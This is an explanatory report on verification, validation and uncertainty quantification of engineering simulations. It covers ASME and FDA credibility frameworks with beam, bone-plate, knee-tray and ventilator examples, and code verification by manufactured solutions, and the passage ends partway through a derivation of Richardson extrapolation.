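# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of engineering simulations

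## What a simulation is and what it means to check one

An engineering simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical system will behave, such as how far a wing bends under load, how hot a heat shield gets, or whether an implant cracks. Engineers rely on simulations because physical tests are slow and expensive, and some can't be done at all. For example, nobody can stage a full reactor accident to see what the cooling system does. Engineers then have to base decisions on computed results, and someone has to judge how far to trust them.

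Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) is the discipline of gathering evidence for that judgement. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation compares the results with measurements to find out how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) identifies what the engineers do not know exactly and computes how much that affects the result. The easiest way to tell the three apart is to follow how a simulation is made and see where each kind of error enters.

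### From a wing to a number

*An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) explains the process with an aircraft wing. Schwer chaired the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) committee that wrote the guide. In the example, someone wants to know how far the wing tip will move under a given load. That deflection is the quantity of interest, the simulation output on which a decision depends.

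The engineer first decides which features of the real wing to keep. The result is a conceptual model, a description of the physics and the assumptions. Schwer's model is a cantilever, a beam held rigidly at one end and free at the other, with a cross-section that varies along its length and a load spread evenly over it. It leaves out rivets, fuel tanks and flaps. If an omitted feature turns out to matter, the error comes from this step, and more computation won't correct it. The rigid support is the most obvious possible source of such an error, because a real wing joins a fuselage that flexes slightly. Schwer points out that even in a laboratory no support is perfectly rigid.

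Next come the equations, which together with their boundary conditions and input data make up the mathematical model. For a slender beam that bends only slightly, Schwer takes Bernoulli-Euler beam theory:

(E · I(x) · y″)″ = w, for 0 < x < L

y(0) = y′(0) = 0 and y″(L) = y‴(L) = 0

Here y is the deflection at distance x from the support, w the load per unit length, L the length of the beam and E the stiffness of its material (Young's modulus). I(x) measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and the primes mark derivatives with respect to x. Under the conditions in the second line, the supported end stays still and level, and no force or moment acts on the tip.

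The theory may be wrong for this beam. Bernoulli-Euler theory neglects shear, which matters in a short, thick beam, so Timoshenko's theory would be a better choice there. The inputs may be wrong too. For a beam of constant cross-section, the equation's exact solution gives a tip deflection of wL⁴/(8EI), so a 1 percent error in the length causes an error of about 4 percent in the deflection, and a beam whose material is 5 percent less stiff than its handbook value bends about 5 percent further.

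Most real shapes have no such formula, so the engineer has to approximate. A common way is to divide the beam into short pieces, called finite elements, so that a program can replace the differential equation with a large set of algebraic ones. This is the computational model. The program may contain mistakes, and even a faultless one returns an approximation, because it represents a continuous beam with a finite number of pieces.

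Paez, Simons and colleagues (2007), in *V&V Example Problem*, estimated this last error for a hollow, tapered beam 72 inches long. As the elements got shorter, the computed tip deflection approached 0.1001 inch. They accepted a model with 68 elements, which gave 0.1006 inch. This differs by half a percent, and the sensors for the planned tests had an error of roughly 1 percent, so the tests could have detected little of the improvement from a finer mesh.

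### Which check covers which step

Verification checks how accurately the computed number solves the model's equations. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, typically by running it on problems with known answers. Solution verification, which Schwer calls calculation verification, estimates the numerical error in one particular result, as with the 68 elements. Neither checks whether a clamped beam adequately represents a wing.

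Validation addresses that question by comparing the computed deflection with a measured one, which tests the conceptual and mathematical models. Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), an article by two ASME staff members, describes verification as checking whether engineers solved the equations correctly and validation as checking whether they solved the correct equations.

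Schwer insists that verification come first. The order matters because errors can cancel each other. Suppose a programming error makes the computed beam 5 percent too flexible, while the assumption of a clamped end makes it 5 percent too stiff. The result will match the test almost perfectly, and an engineer who skipped verification would declare the model sound. If somebody later fixed the bug, the agreement would disappear and the engineer wouldn't know why.

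When a verified model disagrees with good measurements, the engineer can change its form, for instance by giving the beam a flexible support, or calibrate it by adjusting its parameters until its output fits the measurements. Schwer considers calibration the most misunderstood, and so the most abused, way of revising a model. An engineer who tunes a model to the validation tests and then reports a good match with them has shown only that the model can be made to fit those tests.

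In their example, Paez and colleagues avoid this by calibrating with 20 untapered beams and validating with 10 tapered ones, all with the same kind of support. For each calibration beam, they compute the deflection as if the end were clamped and subtract it from the measured deflection. The difference is close to a straight line whose slope is the angle through which the support has turned. Dividing the bending moment at the support by that angle gives the support's stiffness, which averages 1.09 × 10⁷ inch-pounds per radian. Under the test load, a support of that stiffness lets the tip drop about 0.043 inch further than a clamped end would.

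The calculation uses a handbook value for the stiffness of the material. If a beam's material is softer than that, the extra bending will make the support seem softer than it is. Calibrated parameters often compensate for errors elsewhere in a model in this way.

Verification and validation have different meanings in systems engineering. There, verification usually means checking that a product meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it serves its users' needs. This report uses the terms as simulation specialists do.

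### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification draws on every step of the chain and starts by classifying the uncertainties. NASA's (2026) handbook for models and simulations separates aleatory uncertainty, the real variation in a system, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, though it may help describe the variation better.

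A beam example in *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* has both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The goal is to find the probability that the beam deflects by less than 12 millimetres. Load, length, width and material stiffness vary in manufacture and service, so the example treats them as aleatory. The model's error, which an earlier validation study estimated at ±0.3 millimetres, is epistemic, since a better model or more experiments could reduce it.

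This classification depends on the question, though. Material stiffness varies across a production run, but for one beam already on the bench it is a fixed number that nobody has measured yet, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Older documents also use the words differently. The *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), reserves "uncertainty" for lack of knowledge and uses "error" for recognisable deficiencies such as rounding, deliberate simplifications and programming mistakes.

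Once the engineers have described the uncertainties, they compute the effect on the quantity of interest. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), a set of teaching slides, does this for a ball launched at 50 metres per second. The quantity of interest is how far the ball flies. The model predicts 86.61 metres on average, and ten test launches averaged 80.26. The slides give each source of error a size:

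| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Numerical error from finite time steps | 2.78 m |
| Uncertain inputs (air density, drag, speed, angle) | 5.89 m |
| Scatter in the measured range | 2.01 m |
| Bias (average prediction minus average measurement) | 6.35 m |

The first three are standard deviations. ASME takes the square root of the sum of their squares and then adds the bias, which gives a margin of about 13 metres either way. In the example, the user needs a margin of 7 metres. To reduce the margin, ASME proposes determining the drag coefficient more precisely until the input term falls below 3 metres, and shortening the time steps until the numerical term falls below 1 metre.

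By the same formula, the margin would still be about 10 metres after those improvements unless the bias also shrank. It might shrink, because some of the apparent bias may be numerical error from the coarse time steps. The slides sensibly list reassessing the bias as the step after those improvements. According to the slides, adding error and uncertainty in this way is common practice but not strictly correct.

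### Credible for what?

Schwer describes a project meeting at which a newly hired engineer recommends a design change based on colourful plots and many hours of computing. The manager would be unwise to accept the recommendation on looks alone. The manager needs the simulation result to have credibility, meaning that evidence justifies trusting it for one stated use. A model's context of use is the statement of what role it plays in answering a particular question.

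A model can be shown to be credible only for particular uses, because the evidence never covers everything the model could compute. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a city traffic model. If the model is meant for rush hour, it needs to be compared with rush-hour data, and a good match on a quiet Sunday morning is little help. Specialists therefore distinguish the validation domain, the range of conditions in which the model has been compared with measurements, from the application domain, the range in which its predictions will be used.

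The tapered beam shows how narrow a validation domain can be. Paez and colleagues describe the real support as a nonlinear spring, whose stiffness changes with load, but model it as a linear one. They calibrate the spring and validate the beam model under the same load, 3.33 pounds per inch over the outer half of the beam. A linear spring is accurate enough at that load, but their tests give no evidence that it would be at twice the load.

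The required accuracy is also part of the use. Paez and colleagues judge their beam model by three criteria. With the support stiffness set to its average, the model passes the first because the predicted deflections at all four sensors are within 10 percent of the average measurement. It passes the second because they are also within three standard deviations of that average.

The third criterion is harder to meet. The support stiffness now varies at random, as it did among the calibration beams, and 20 simulated beams are compared with 10 tested ones to judge whether both sets could plausibly come from the same population. The model had to reach a probability score of 0.88 at two or more sensors, and it fell short at all four. Whether the model is "validated" therefore depends on its use. It is adequate for estimating a typical deflection to within 10 percent, but inadequate for reproducing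 how deflections are distributed across beams.

The US Department of Defense took the same view in *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), where a simulation's capability and accuracy matter only relative to what the application needs. (The A stands for accreditation, the official decision to accept a simulation for a use.) The AIAA committee went further and described verification and validation as historical statements, meaning evidence that a model once reached a given accuracy on given problems. On that reading, they are not direct evidence of the next prediction's accuracy. Schwer is more optimistic and writes that a model that passes its planned tests can be used with confidence for the intended predictions, but also lists how much confidence to place in predictions beyond the tested range as an open problem.

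### The standards and what they leave to the user

The AIAA guide of 1998 was the first engineering standards document on the verification and validation of simulations, according to *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016). It dealt with fluid flow, and its committee encouraged specialists in solid mechanics to write a counterpart. ASME chartered a committee to do so in 2001. Schwer recalls that the members naively expected to adapt the AIAA text with little trouble. They took five years to agree on a guide of some 30 pages. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, which had produced much of the recent progress in the field, were particularly well represented on the committee.

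ASME published the result, V&V 10, in 2006 and reissued it as a standard in 2019. In 2021 the parent committee changed its name from V&V to VVUQ to emphasize uncertainty quantification. Both prefixes are still used, and V&V 10 and VVUQ 10 are the same document.

ASME lists eleven documents in its March 2026 brochure. VVUQ 1 (2022) defines the terminology. VVUQ 10 covers solid mechanics, with a worked example in 10.1 and the role of uncertainty quantification in 10.2. VVUQ 20 covers fluid dynamics and heat transfer, and 20.1 extends its comparison with experiments to many measurements at once. VVUQ 30.1 explains how to relate scaled-down experiments to full-size nuclear plants, and VVUQ 40 covers medical devices.

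The other three are recent. VVUQ 60.1 is ASME's *Considerations and Questionnaire for Selecting Computational Physics Simulation Software* (2025). VVUQ 50.1, ASME's *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026), covers a model's life from its first requirements to its retirement. It is dated 2025 but came out in January 2026. VVUQ 40.1, ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), applies the medical-device framework to the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. ASME also has a subcommittee on machine learning, but the brochure lists no document from it.

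Such documents mostly set out concepts and procedures and leave the user to decide how accurate a simulation must be. AIAA's committee wrote that engineering simulations "only need to be useful, not perfect", and that the required accuracy must be determined for each use. VVUQ 20 gives a method for quantifying accuracy for a specified variable at a specified validation point. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), the medical-device standard, leaves even the amount of checking to "sound engineering judgment". In the abstract of VVUQ 50.1, ASME describes its family of standards as concerned with "model quantitative accuracy but not end application requirements".

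Szabó, in *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, an essay on a simulation software company's website, objects that compliance with the ASME and NASA standards does not establish what decision-makers most want to know, which is whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision at hand. This is a fair description of compliance, but it is hard to see what a committee could do about it. The tolerable error in a wing's deflection, for example, depends on the aircraft and on the consequences of getting the number wrong.

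The ASME guide calls for engineers to write a plan that states the accuracy requirement, the experiments and the method of comparison. Schwer advises drawing up that plan before the work starts. An engineer who sets the accuracy requirement after seeing the comparison can choose one that almost any model would pass.

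## Setting how much evidence a model needs, as medical regulators do

An engineer who writes the validation plan in advance still has to decide how strict it should be. Medical device makers have an explicit procedure for this, ASME's 2018 standard V&V 40. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, a paper on simulated patients in critical care, notes that the standard helps engineers decide how rigorous verification and validation need to be, but does not explain how to carry them out. The more a decision relies on a model, and the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence the model needs.

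The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, based its own guidance on this standard in 2023.

### One model in two roles

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons use to repair a broken rib. The model simulates four-point bending, a standard bench test in which two rollers support the plate from below while two others press down on it.

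The procedure starts with the question of interest, the specific question that someone has to answer. In slides presenting the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) advises that this question should be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" For example, a simulation can help to answer whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading it is likely to undergo.

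Park and Lee imagine a manufacturer with two plans. The first is to change the number of screw holes, and the manufacturer needs to know whether this makes the plate perform worse in the bending test. The second is to sell plates that are already curved to fit the rib. For this plan, Park and Lee ask whether the model can accurately predict how the curved plates perform. By Pathmanathan's advice, this question is poorly chosen because it is about the model, and a better one would be whether the curved plates are strong enough.

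The next step is to state the context of use. For the change of holes, the simulation is the only evidence because nobody tests the new design. For the curved plates, the manufacturer also bends real plates, and the decision relies mainly on those tests.

The engineer then grades the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. This risk has two components. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. In FDA's (2024) webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan stressed that decision consequence does not depend on the model. The engineer should consider what would happen if the answer to the question were wrong, whatever evidence it was based on.

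| | Changing the number of holes | Adding curved plates |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | Only evidence | Supplement to bench tests |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Largest acceptable difference from the bench test | 5%, with uncertainty estimated | 10% |

The consequence is the same in both columns because, under either plan, a plate that bends or breaks can injure the patient or lead to another operation. Only the model's role differs, and that halves the acceptable error.

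### From a risk grade to a list of tasks

V&V 40 divides the work into credibility factors, each with a scale of two to four grades. Park and Lee use 23 factors, of which five concern verification, sixteen concern validation, and two concern applicability, meaning how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use.

One factor is the number of test samples. Its lowest grade, a, means a single sample. Grade b means more than one sample but too few to be statistically relevant, and grade c means a statistically relevant number. The engineer chooses a target grade for each factor based on the model risk, so a high-risk model should generally have targets near the top of each scale.

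Park and Lee set the same targets for both uses, reasoning that work rigorous enough for the riskier use is also enough for the other. Their two cases therefore require the same amount of work but have different accuracy limits. A manufacturer who needed the model only as a supplement could have set lower targets and done less work.

For the riskier use, Park and Lee aimed for b or c on the three-grade scales and c or d on the four-grade ones, but they set some grades lower. The number and range of test conditions both get an a, because they tested the plates in only one way. This is defensible, since the question is about performance in that one test. However, the model has no evidence for any other kind of loading, and Park and Lee say that its range of application is deliberately narrow.

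The grade for numerical error from the mesh is b. The modelers checked that the results converged as the elements got smaller, but did not estimate the remaining error. They set that error to zero when they later compared the model with the bench test.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

The next step after the tests is to judge adequacy, meaning whether the evidence supports using the model in the stated role. Park and Lee tested five plates and discarded one that slipped, leaving four. The model's bending stiffness was 2.2 percent too high, and its predicted force for bending the plate by 10 millimetres was 4.7 percent too low. The error in force was the largest of the five differences, so the model met the 5 percent limit on every output.

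The model did less well on a second check, where two of the five differences were larger than the estimated uncertainty could explain. For the force at 10 millimetres, the difference was 6.8 newtons and the uncertainty was 3.0 newtons. Park and Lee still judged the model acceptable because the errors were below 5 percent.

That verdict depends on the friction between the plate and the rollers. Park and Lee tried friction coefficients from 0.05 to 0.3 and adopted 0.1 because, by their account, it brought the results closest to the bench test. The comparison is therefore partly a calibration, the abuse that Schwer warned about. At 0.05, the force at 10 millimetres would have been 9 percent too low, and at 0.2, the force at which the plate starts to bend permanently would have been 7 percent too high. Either error would have exceeded the 5 percent limit. Park and Lee also left friction out of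 the uncertainty calculation.

The model predicts that adding holes changes the plate's performance by less than 0.2 percent. A predicted difference between two similar designs can be more accurate than either prediction alone, because errors common to both cancel. But nobody bent a plate with more holes. The model also replaces the threaded holes with smooth cylinders, a simplification that is more serious than usual when the question is about holes. Park and Lee acknowledge that a physical test of the new design would add useful evidence.

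### Letting the simulation choose what to test

A simulation can also help decide which physical test to run. ASME (2026) gives an example in VVUQ 40.1, its technical report on the tibial tray of an artificial knee. A tray design comes in several sizes, and the manufacturer has to show that they withstand repeated loading. Engineers simulate the standard fatigue test, ISO 14879-1, to find the size most likely to fail, and the laboratory then tests only that size. If it survives, the manufacturer infers that the others would too.

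The question of interest is therefore which size is the worst case, and the model's context of use is ranking the sizes by computed stress. The model does not have to predict how many load cycles a tray survives, because the physical test measures that. The computed stresses can be wrong, as long as they are off by about the same proportion for every size.

The model's influence on the choice of size is high unless the engineers have other evidence for that choice, such as earlier tests of similar trays. The physical test that follows can't reveal a wrong ranking. If the model picks the wrong size, the laboratory tests a stronger tray, the tray passes, and the weakest one goes to patients untested. The most useful validation would measure stresses on several sizes and check that the model ranks them correctly.

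ASTM (2019), another standards organisation, has a separate practice for simulating tibial trays. It describes how one laboratory compared computed stresses with strain-gauge measurements at two places on a tray. The computed stress was 6.8 percent too low at one place and 3.1 percent too high at the other. ASTM advises manufacturers to take these errors into account when they choose the worst-case size.

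Errors of that size could reverse a close ranking. Suppose the computed peak stress is 100 megapascals in one tray and 105 in another, so the laboratory tests the second as the worst case. If the first peak is where the model underestimates stress and the second is where it overestimates, the true stresses are about 107 and 102, and the laboratory has tested the wrong tray. If the computed gap were 20 percent, the same errors would not change the ranking.

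### Evidence when a bench test is impossible

V&V 40 relies on engineers being able to compare the model with a well-controlled bench test. This is possible for a model of a bone plate but not for a model of a patient's lungs. The FDA issued *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* in November 2023 partly to fill that gap. The guidance covers models based on physics or on known biological mechanisms.

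The guidance has nine steps. The first three are the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, as in V&V 40. The fourth is new. The applicant identifies which kinds of evidence it will collect, and Pathmanathan lists eight:

| Category | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests that the program implements the model's equations correctly |
| 2. Calibration | How well the model fits data after adjustment of its parameters |
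| 3. Bench test validation | Comparison with laboratory tests |
| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with data from animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of a range of simulated patients with data on a real population |
| 6. Emergent behaviour | Known phenomena that the model reproduces though nobody programmed them in |
| 7. Plausibility | Arguments that the equations and assumptions are reasonable |
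| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty | Numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of the context of use |

The order is not a ranking. The FDA recommends that every submission include code verification, some evidence about numerical error, and either validation or other evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour.

In the fifth step, the applicant sets credibility factors and target grades for each kind of evidence. In the sixth, the applicant explains why the planned evidence would be enough. The FDA recommends submitting the plan for comments at this point. The applicant then carries out the plan, judges whether the actual results are enough, and writes a report.

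*Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to a simulated patient on a ventilator. The model is meant for testing software that weans patients off the ventilator by gradually reducing its support until they can breathe alone. Testing on the model would be an alternative to animal tests, before any trial in people. Hennigs and colleagues assessed only the model and did not run the simulated trial of the software.

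They graded the model's influence as medium and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, which gives a medium-low risk. They required predictions to lie within a 90 percent confidence interval of the comparison data or to differ from the data by no more than 10 percent on average. Where neither criterion applied, they accepted a well-reasoned justification. The model met the numerical limits in five tests against published data, including data on how breathing responds to carbon dioxide.

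The most demanding test used recordings from four ventilated patients. Hennigs and colleagues fitted the model to one part of each recording, then used the same parameters to predict a later part. For the reference patient, fitting reduced the typical error in predicted lung volume from 131 to 42 millilitres. Across the four patients, the typical error after fitting ranged from 21 to 118 millilitres.

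The largest error was for the patient whose ventilator pressure changed in the later part of the recording. Weaning software also works by changing a pressure setting, though a different one, so this patient's recording may be the closest to the intended use. One case isn't enough to tell whether the model is generally less accurate when settings change, and this would be worth testing before relying on the model.

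Hennigs and colleagues also graded each test on a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good). The four-patient test got the lowest average, 1.58, mainly because the sample was small. The review of the model's plausibility, which relied on literature and expert opinion, got the highest, 3.29. The overall average of 2.15 does not show that the model's strongest evidence came from the review, which involved the least contact with patients.

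Their code verification was also unfinished. They state that all the validation results depend on the program being correct, and that verification must be complete before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission. They still describe the model as fit for purpose in medium-low-risk preclinical trials. "Provisionally" fit would be more accurate, and they use that word about their argument elsewhere in the paper.

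### What a regulator's acceptance establishes

The best-known precedent for simulated patients is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which developers use to test algorithms that measure blood sugar and dose insulin automatically. Regulators accepted it in place of animal trials, and Hennigs and colleagues credit it with setting a template for evidence from simulated patients.

Acceptance in that case meant that a developer could use simulated results to justify going on to the next stage. Trials in people still have to establish that an algorithm that works on the simulator also works in people. Acceptance for insulin dosing also does not carry over to other questions, such as the effect of a new diabetes drug. If a widely accepted simulator leaves out something that real patients do, every developer who relies on it will miss the same problem.

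In an in silico clinical trial, engineers test a simulated device on virtual patients who represent the people the device is meant for. Pathmanathan's example is VICTRE, a simulated breast-imaging trial from the FDA's laboratories. When virtual patients replace human participants, the model can influence the decision much more than in a preclinical test, and it can therefore need much more evidence.

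At the FDA webinar, someone asked whether the agency could approve a class III device, the highest-risk category in the United States, on simulation alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, answered that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". Both influence and consequence would be at or near their maximum. Donaldson thought it would be easier to combine real clinical data with simulated data.

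Some devices include a model that simulates the individual patient and shows the result to a doctor. For these devices, the FDA has to review the test data in the application and also judge how reliable the model will be in everyday use, with patients nobody has simulated yet. The model's influence is high if the doctor has no other information for choosing a treatment.

### Does the applicant mark its own work?

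The applicant grades the risk, chooses the factors, sets the targets and argues that it has met them. A company that wants to avoid an expensive test therefore has an incentive to grade the risk low. Brent Craven, a senior science adviser at the FDA, called the justification "somewhat subjective sometimes" at the agency's webinar and noted that even V&V 40 provides no way to quantify a model's final credibility.

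The ventilator study shows how much room there is for judgment in the grading. Hennigs and colleagues grade the model's influence on the decision about whether the weaning software is safe for patients, and call it medium because bench, animal and clinical data will also count. But they grade the consequence of a mistake only for the preclinical evaluation, and call it low because later checks would catch the mistake.

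The grades for influence and consequence are each reasonable, but for different decisions. If the decision is whether the software is safe for patients, the consequence can hardly be low, because a wrong answer could seriously harm someone. If the decision is only whether to go on to the next round of tests, the consequence may well be low, but the simulation could be the main evidence, and its influence would be high. Either way, the overall risk could be higher than medium-low. The later checks lower the assessed risk twice, once by reducing the simulation's influence as other evidence and once by reducing the consequence as protection against harm.

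The FDA's guidance expressly allows an applicant who misses a target to explain why the results are adequate anyway. Staff at the webinar also said that applicants with an in-between risk, such as medium-high, can try to justify any grade on a factor's scale.

In a real submission, however, the applicant does not have the final say. FDA reviewers can reject the risk grade, ask for more samples or refuse the application. If the applicant sends in its plan before doing the tests, reviewers can object before anyone knows which limits the model will pass. The procedure also breaks one vague judgement into many small ones, and the applicant must write each one down. Outsiders can spot the mismatch in the ventilator study, or the single test condition in the rib-plate study, because the papers state every grade and the reason for it.

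This reply is convincing when an independent reviewer sees the plan first. But submitting the plan is optional, and in the two studies here the researchers assessed their own models. There is also a problem a reviewer can't fix, which is that the grades mostly measure how thorough the work was, and none of the nine steps involves checking whether models with higher grades made better predictions once the devices were in use.

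### The draft for AI in drug decisions

The 2023 guidance excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. When a model combines physics with machine learning, FDA staff advise assessing the two parts separately as far as possible. The agency's device centre wrote the guidance, and its drug centre did not review it.

On January 7, 2025, the FDA issued a separate draft for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), its framework has seven steps. As in the earlier framework, the steps begin with the question of interest and the context of use, and model risk combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. The applicant writes a plan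 for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for its role.

Drug developers are already working with this approach. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) applies it to AI models that allow a clinical trial to enrol fewer patients. The model computes a value for each patient, which statisticians use to analyse the trial. The paper recommends that the developer's plan describe the model's context of use, its risk, and how the team built and evaluated it, and that regulators have the chance to comment on the plan.

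The FDA had not published a final version of the draft by November 2026. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten principles for good AI practice in drug development, but McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that these are not formal guidance. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported in July that the drug centre had 85 guidance documents on its agenda, including a new one on quality assurance for AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

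Marty Makary, the commissioner who had promoted AI at the FDA, has left, and so has the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still calls AI a top priority, but that the departures have made it uncertain how fast the agency will move.

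## Checking the code and estimating numerical error

Verification has two parts that use related methods: code verification, which checks the program, and solution verification, which checks a single result. According to Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, a team can generally verify a code once for a given set of options but has to repeat solution verification for every run that differs significantly from earlier ones.

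### How fast the error should shrink

The equation −u″ = f for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends, can describe the steady temperature u of a rod with both ends at zero degrees and a heat source f along its length.

A program can't compute u at infinitely many points. It computes values at points a distance h apart, and it replaces the derivative with a formula that uses only those values. Engineers call this replacement discretization. The usual choice here is the central difference, and a Taylor series shows how far it is from the true derivative:

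[u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h² = u″(x) + (h²/12) u⁗(x) + terms in h⁴ and higher

When h is small, the h² term dominates, so halving the spacing should divide the error by about four. In general, the error is roughly C·hᵖ, where C depends on the problem and p is the order of accuracy. Theory gives the formal order, which is 2 for central differences. Running the program gives the observed order. If the error is E₁ on a fine grid and E₂ on a grid with r times the spacing, then

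p = ln(E₂ / E₁) / ln r

Roy ranks four ways of checking a code. The weakest is to have an expert judge whether the output seems right. The other three, in increasing strength, are to measure the error against a known solution, to check that the error shrinks on finer grids, and to check that it shrinks at the expected rate. Roy recommends the last, the order-of-accuracy test, because it is the hardest to pass and so the most sensitive to mistakes.

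### Manufacturing a solution

The order test needs an exact solution, and complicated equations have few of them. The exact solutions that exist often don't test every part of the program. For example, in flow between a fixed plate and a sliding one, the exact velocity changes linearly across the gap. The second derivative that represents friction in the fluid is therefore zero, and a program with an error in that term could still get the right answer.

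The method of manufactured solutions avoids the problem by working backwards. The tester chooses a solution, which need not be physically realistic, then works out the source term that would produce it. For the rod, let u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the source must be f = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this f and the two end values, and the program should return the sine curve.

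With a spacing of 1/4 there are three unknown values, and the two outer ones are equal by symmetry. The equations are 16(2u₁ − u₂) = 6.979 and 16(2u₂ − 2u₁) = 9.870, which give u₂ = 1.0530 at the midpoint. The exact value is 1, so the error is 0.0530. The table gives the largest error on each of three grids for a correct program and for two programs with mistakes.

| Spacing | Correct program | u″ multiplied by 1.05 | Loop stops one point early |
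|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | 0.0029 | 0.7071 |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 0.0353 | 0.3827 |
| 1/16 | 0.0032 | 0.0446 | 0.1951 |
| Observed order, last two grids | 2.01 | −0.34 | 0.97 |

On the coarsest grid, the program with the stray factor is far more accurate than the correct one, because the factor makes the values about 5 percent too low and the coarse grid makes them about 5 percent too high. A tester who measured the error on that grid alone would choose the wrong program. On finer grids, the faulty program's error grows towards 0.048 because the program is converging to the solution of a different equation.

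The short loop leaves the last value before the right-hand end at zero. The program's errors still shrink, so it would pass a test that checked only for convergence. But the errors halve with each refinement instead of falling by a factor of four, so the observed order is about 1.

Roy applied the method to two flow codes, Premo and Wind, using the equations for frictionless gas flow and five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Premo's observed order settled at the expected value of 2. Wind's seemed to settle slightly above 2, but Roy thought finer grids were needed to confirm this. Roy considered both codes verified, but only for the options the test used, and noted that a more general test would use stretched and skewed grids.

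The choice of solution affects which mistakes the test can reveal. The sine curve is zero at both ends, so a program that ignored the end values it was given and always used zero would pass. An exponential would reveal that mistake. Roy advises choosing smooth functions whose derivatives do not vanish and making sure that no term of the equation dominates the others.

Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, used blind tests to see which mistakes the method exposes. They report that it can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It generally can't find mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. It also requires access to the code, because the program has to accept an arbitrary source term. Each new option that changes the equations needs a new source term.

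### Faults in working scientific software

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports two large studies of how common mistakes are in scientific software and how they affect results. Between 1990 and 1994, Hatton ran automatic checkers on 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C, from 123 packages in regular use. These tools check a program, without running it, for misuse of the programming language, such as using a variable before giving it a value.

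Hatton concluded that commercial software had about 12 serious faults per 1000 executable lines in Fortran and about 8 in C. The figure for C is uncertain, since a table in the same paper gives one serious fault per 205 lines, or about 5 per 1000. Such a fault may never cause harm if nobody runs the program in the circumstances that trigger it.

The other study therefore compared the output of nine packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. The packages applied the same published algorithms to the same data with the same settings. They agreed to within about 0.001 percent after reading the data, but to only about one significant figure by the stage at which a geologist would inspect the result. Geologists relied on two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions, and Hatton warned that such differences could put a 20-million-dollar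 well in the wrong place. The abstract of the original 1994 paper, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), reports that disagreement grew by about 1 percent per 4000 lines of code.

There is good evidence that software faults caused much of this. An earlier study had found that one package gave results agreeing to four figures on different computers, so differences in hardware could explain little of it. Several times Hatton's team reported a discrepancy to the developers, who each time found a fault and, by correcting it, removed the discrepancy. Some outputs were also shifted by one or two time steps, a mistake much like the short loop in the table.

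But nobody knew the right output, so the study measured disagreement rather than error. It also covered only one industry, with very noisy data, more than thirty years ago, so its rates are a poor basis for judging a modern code. Hatton later noted in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers had put much more effort into measuring the density of defects than into measuring their effect on results.

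Hatton advised confirming any computed result with at least one independently written program. Roy is more cautious, because agreement with an unverified code proves little and new codes often reuse algorithms from old ones, along with their errors. Manufactured solutions avoid this weakness because the tester knows the exact answer.

### Estimating the error in a real run

In a real problem nobody knows the exact solution F, so the engineer has to infer the error from how the answer changes between grids. Lewis Fry Richardson did this in 1910 for the stresses in a masonry dam, which he had calculated by hand. Suppose a program gives the values f₁, f₂ and f₃ on grids with spacing h, rh and r²h. If the error follows C·hᵖ, then

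f₁ = F + C·hᵖ
f₂ = F + C·rᵖ·hᵖ
f₃ = F + C·r²ᵖ·hᵖ

Subtracting neighbouring lines removes F. The difference f₃ − f₂ is then rᵖ times as large as f₂ − f₁, which gives the order:

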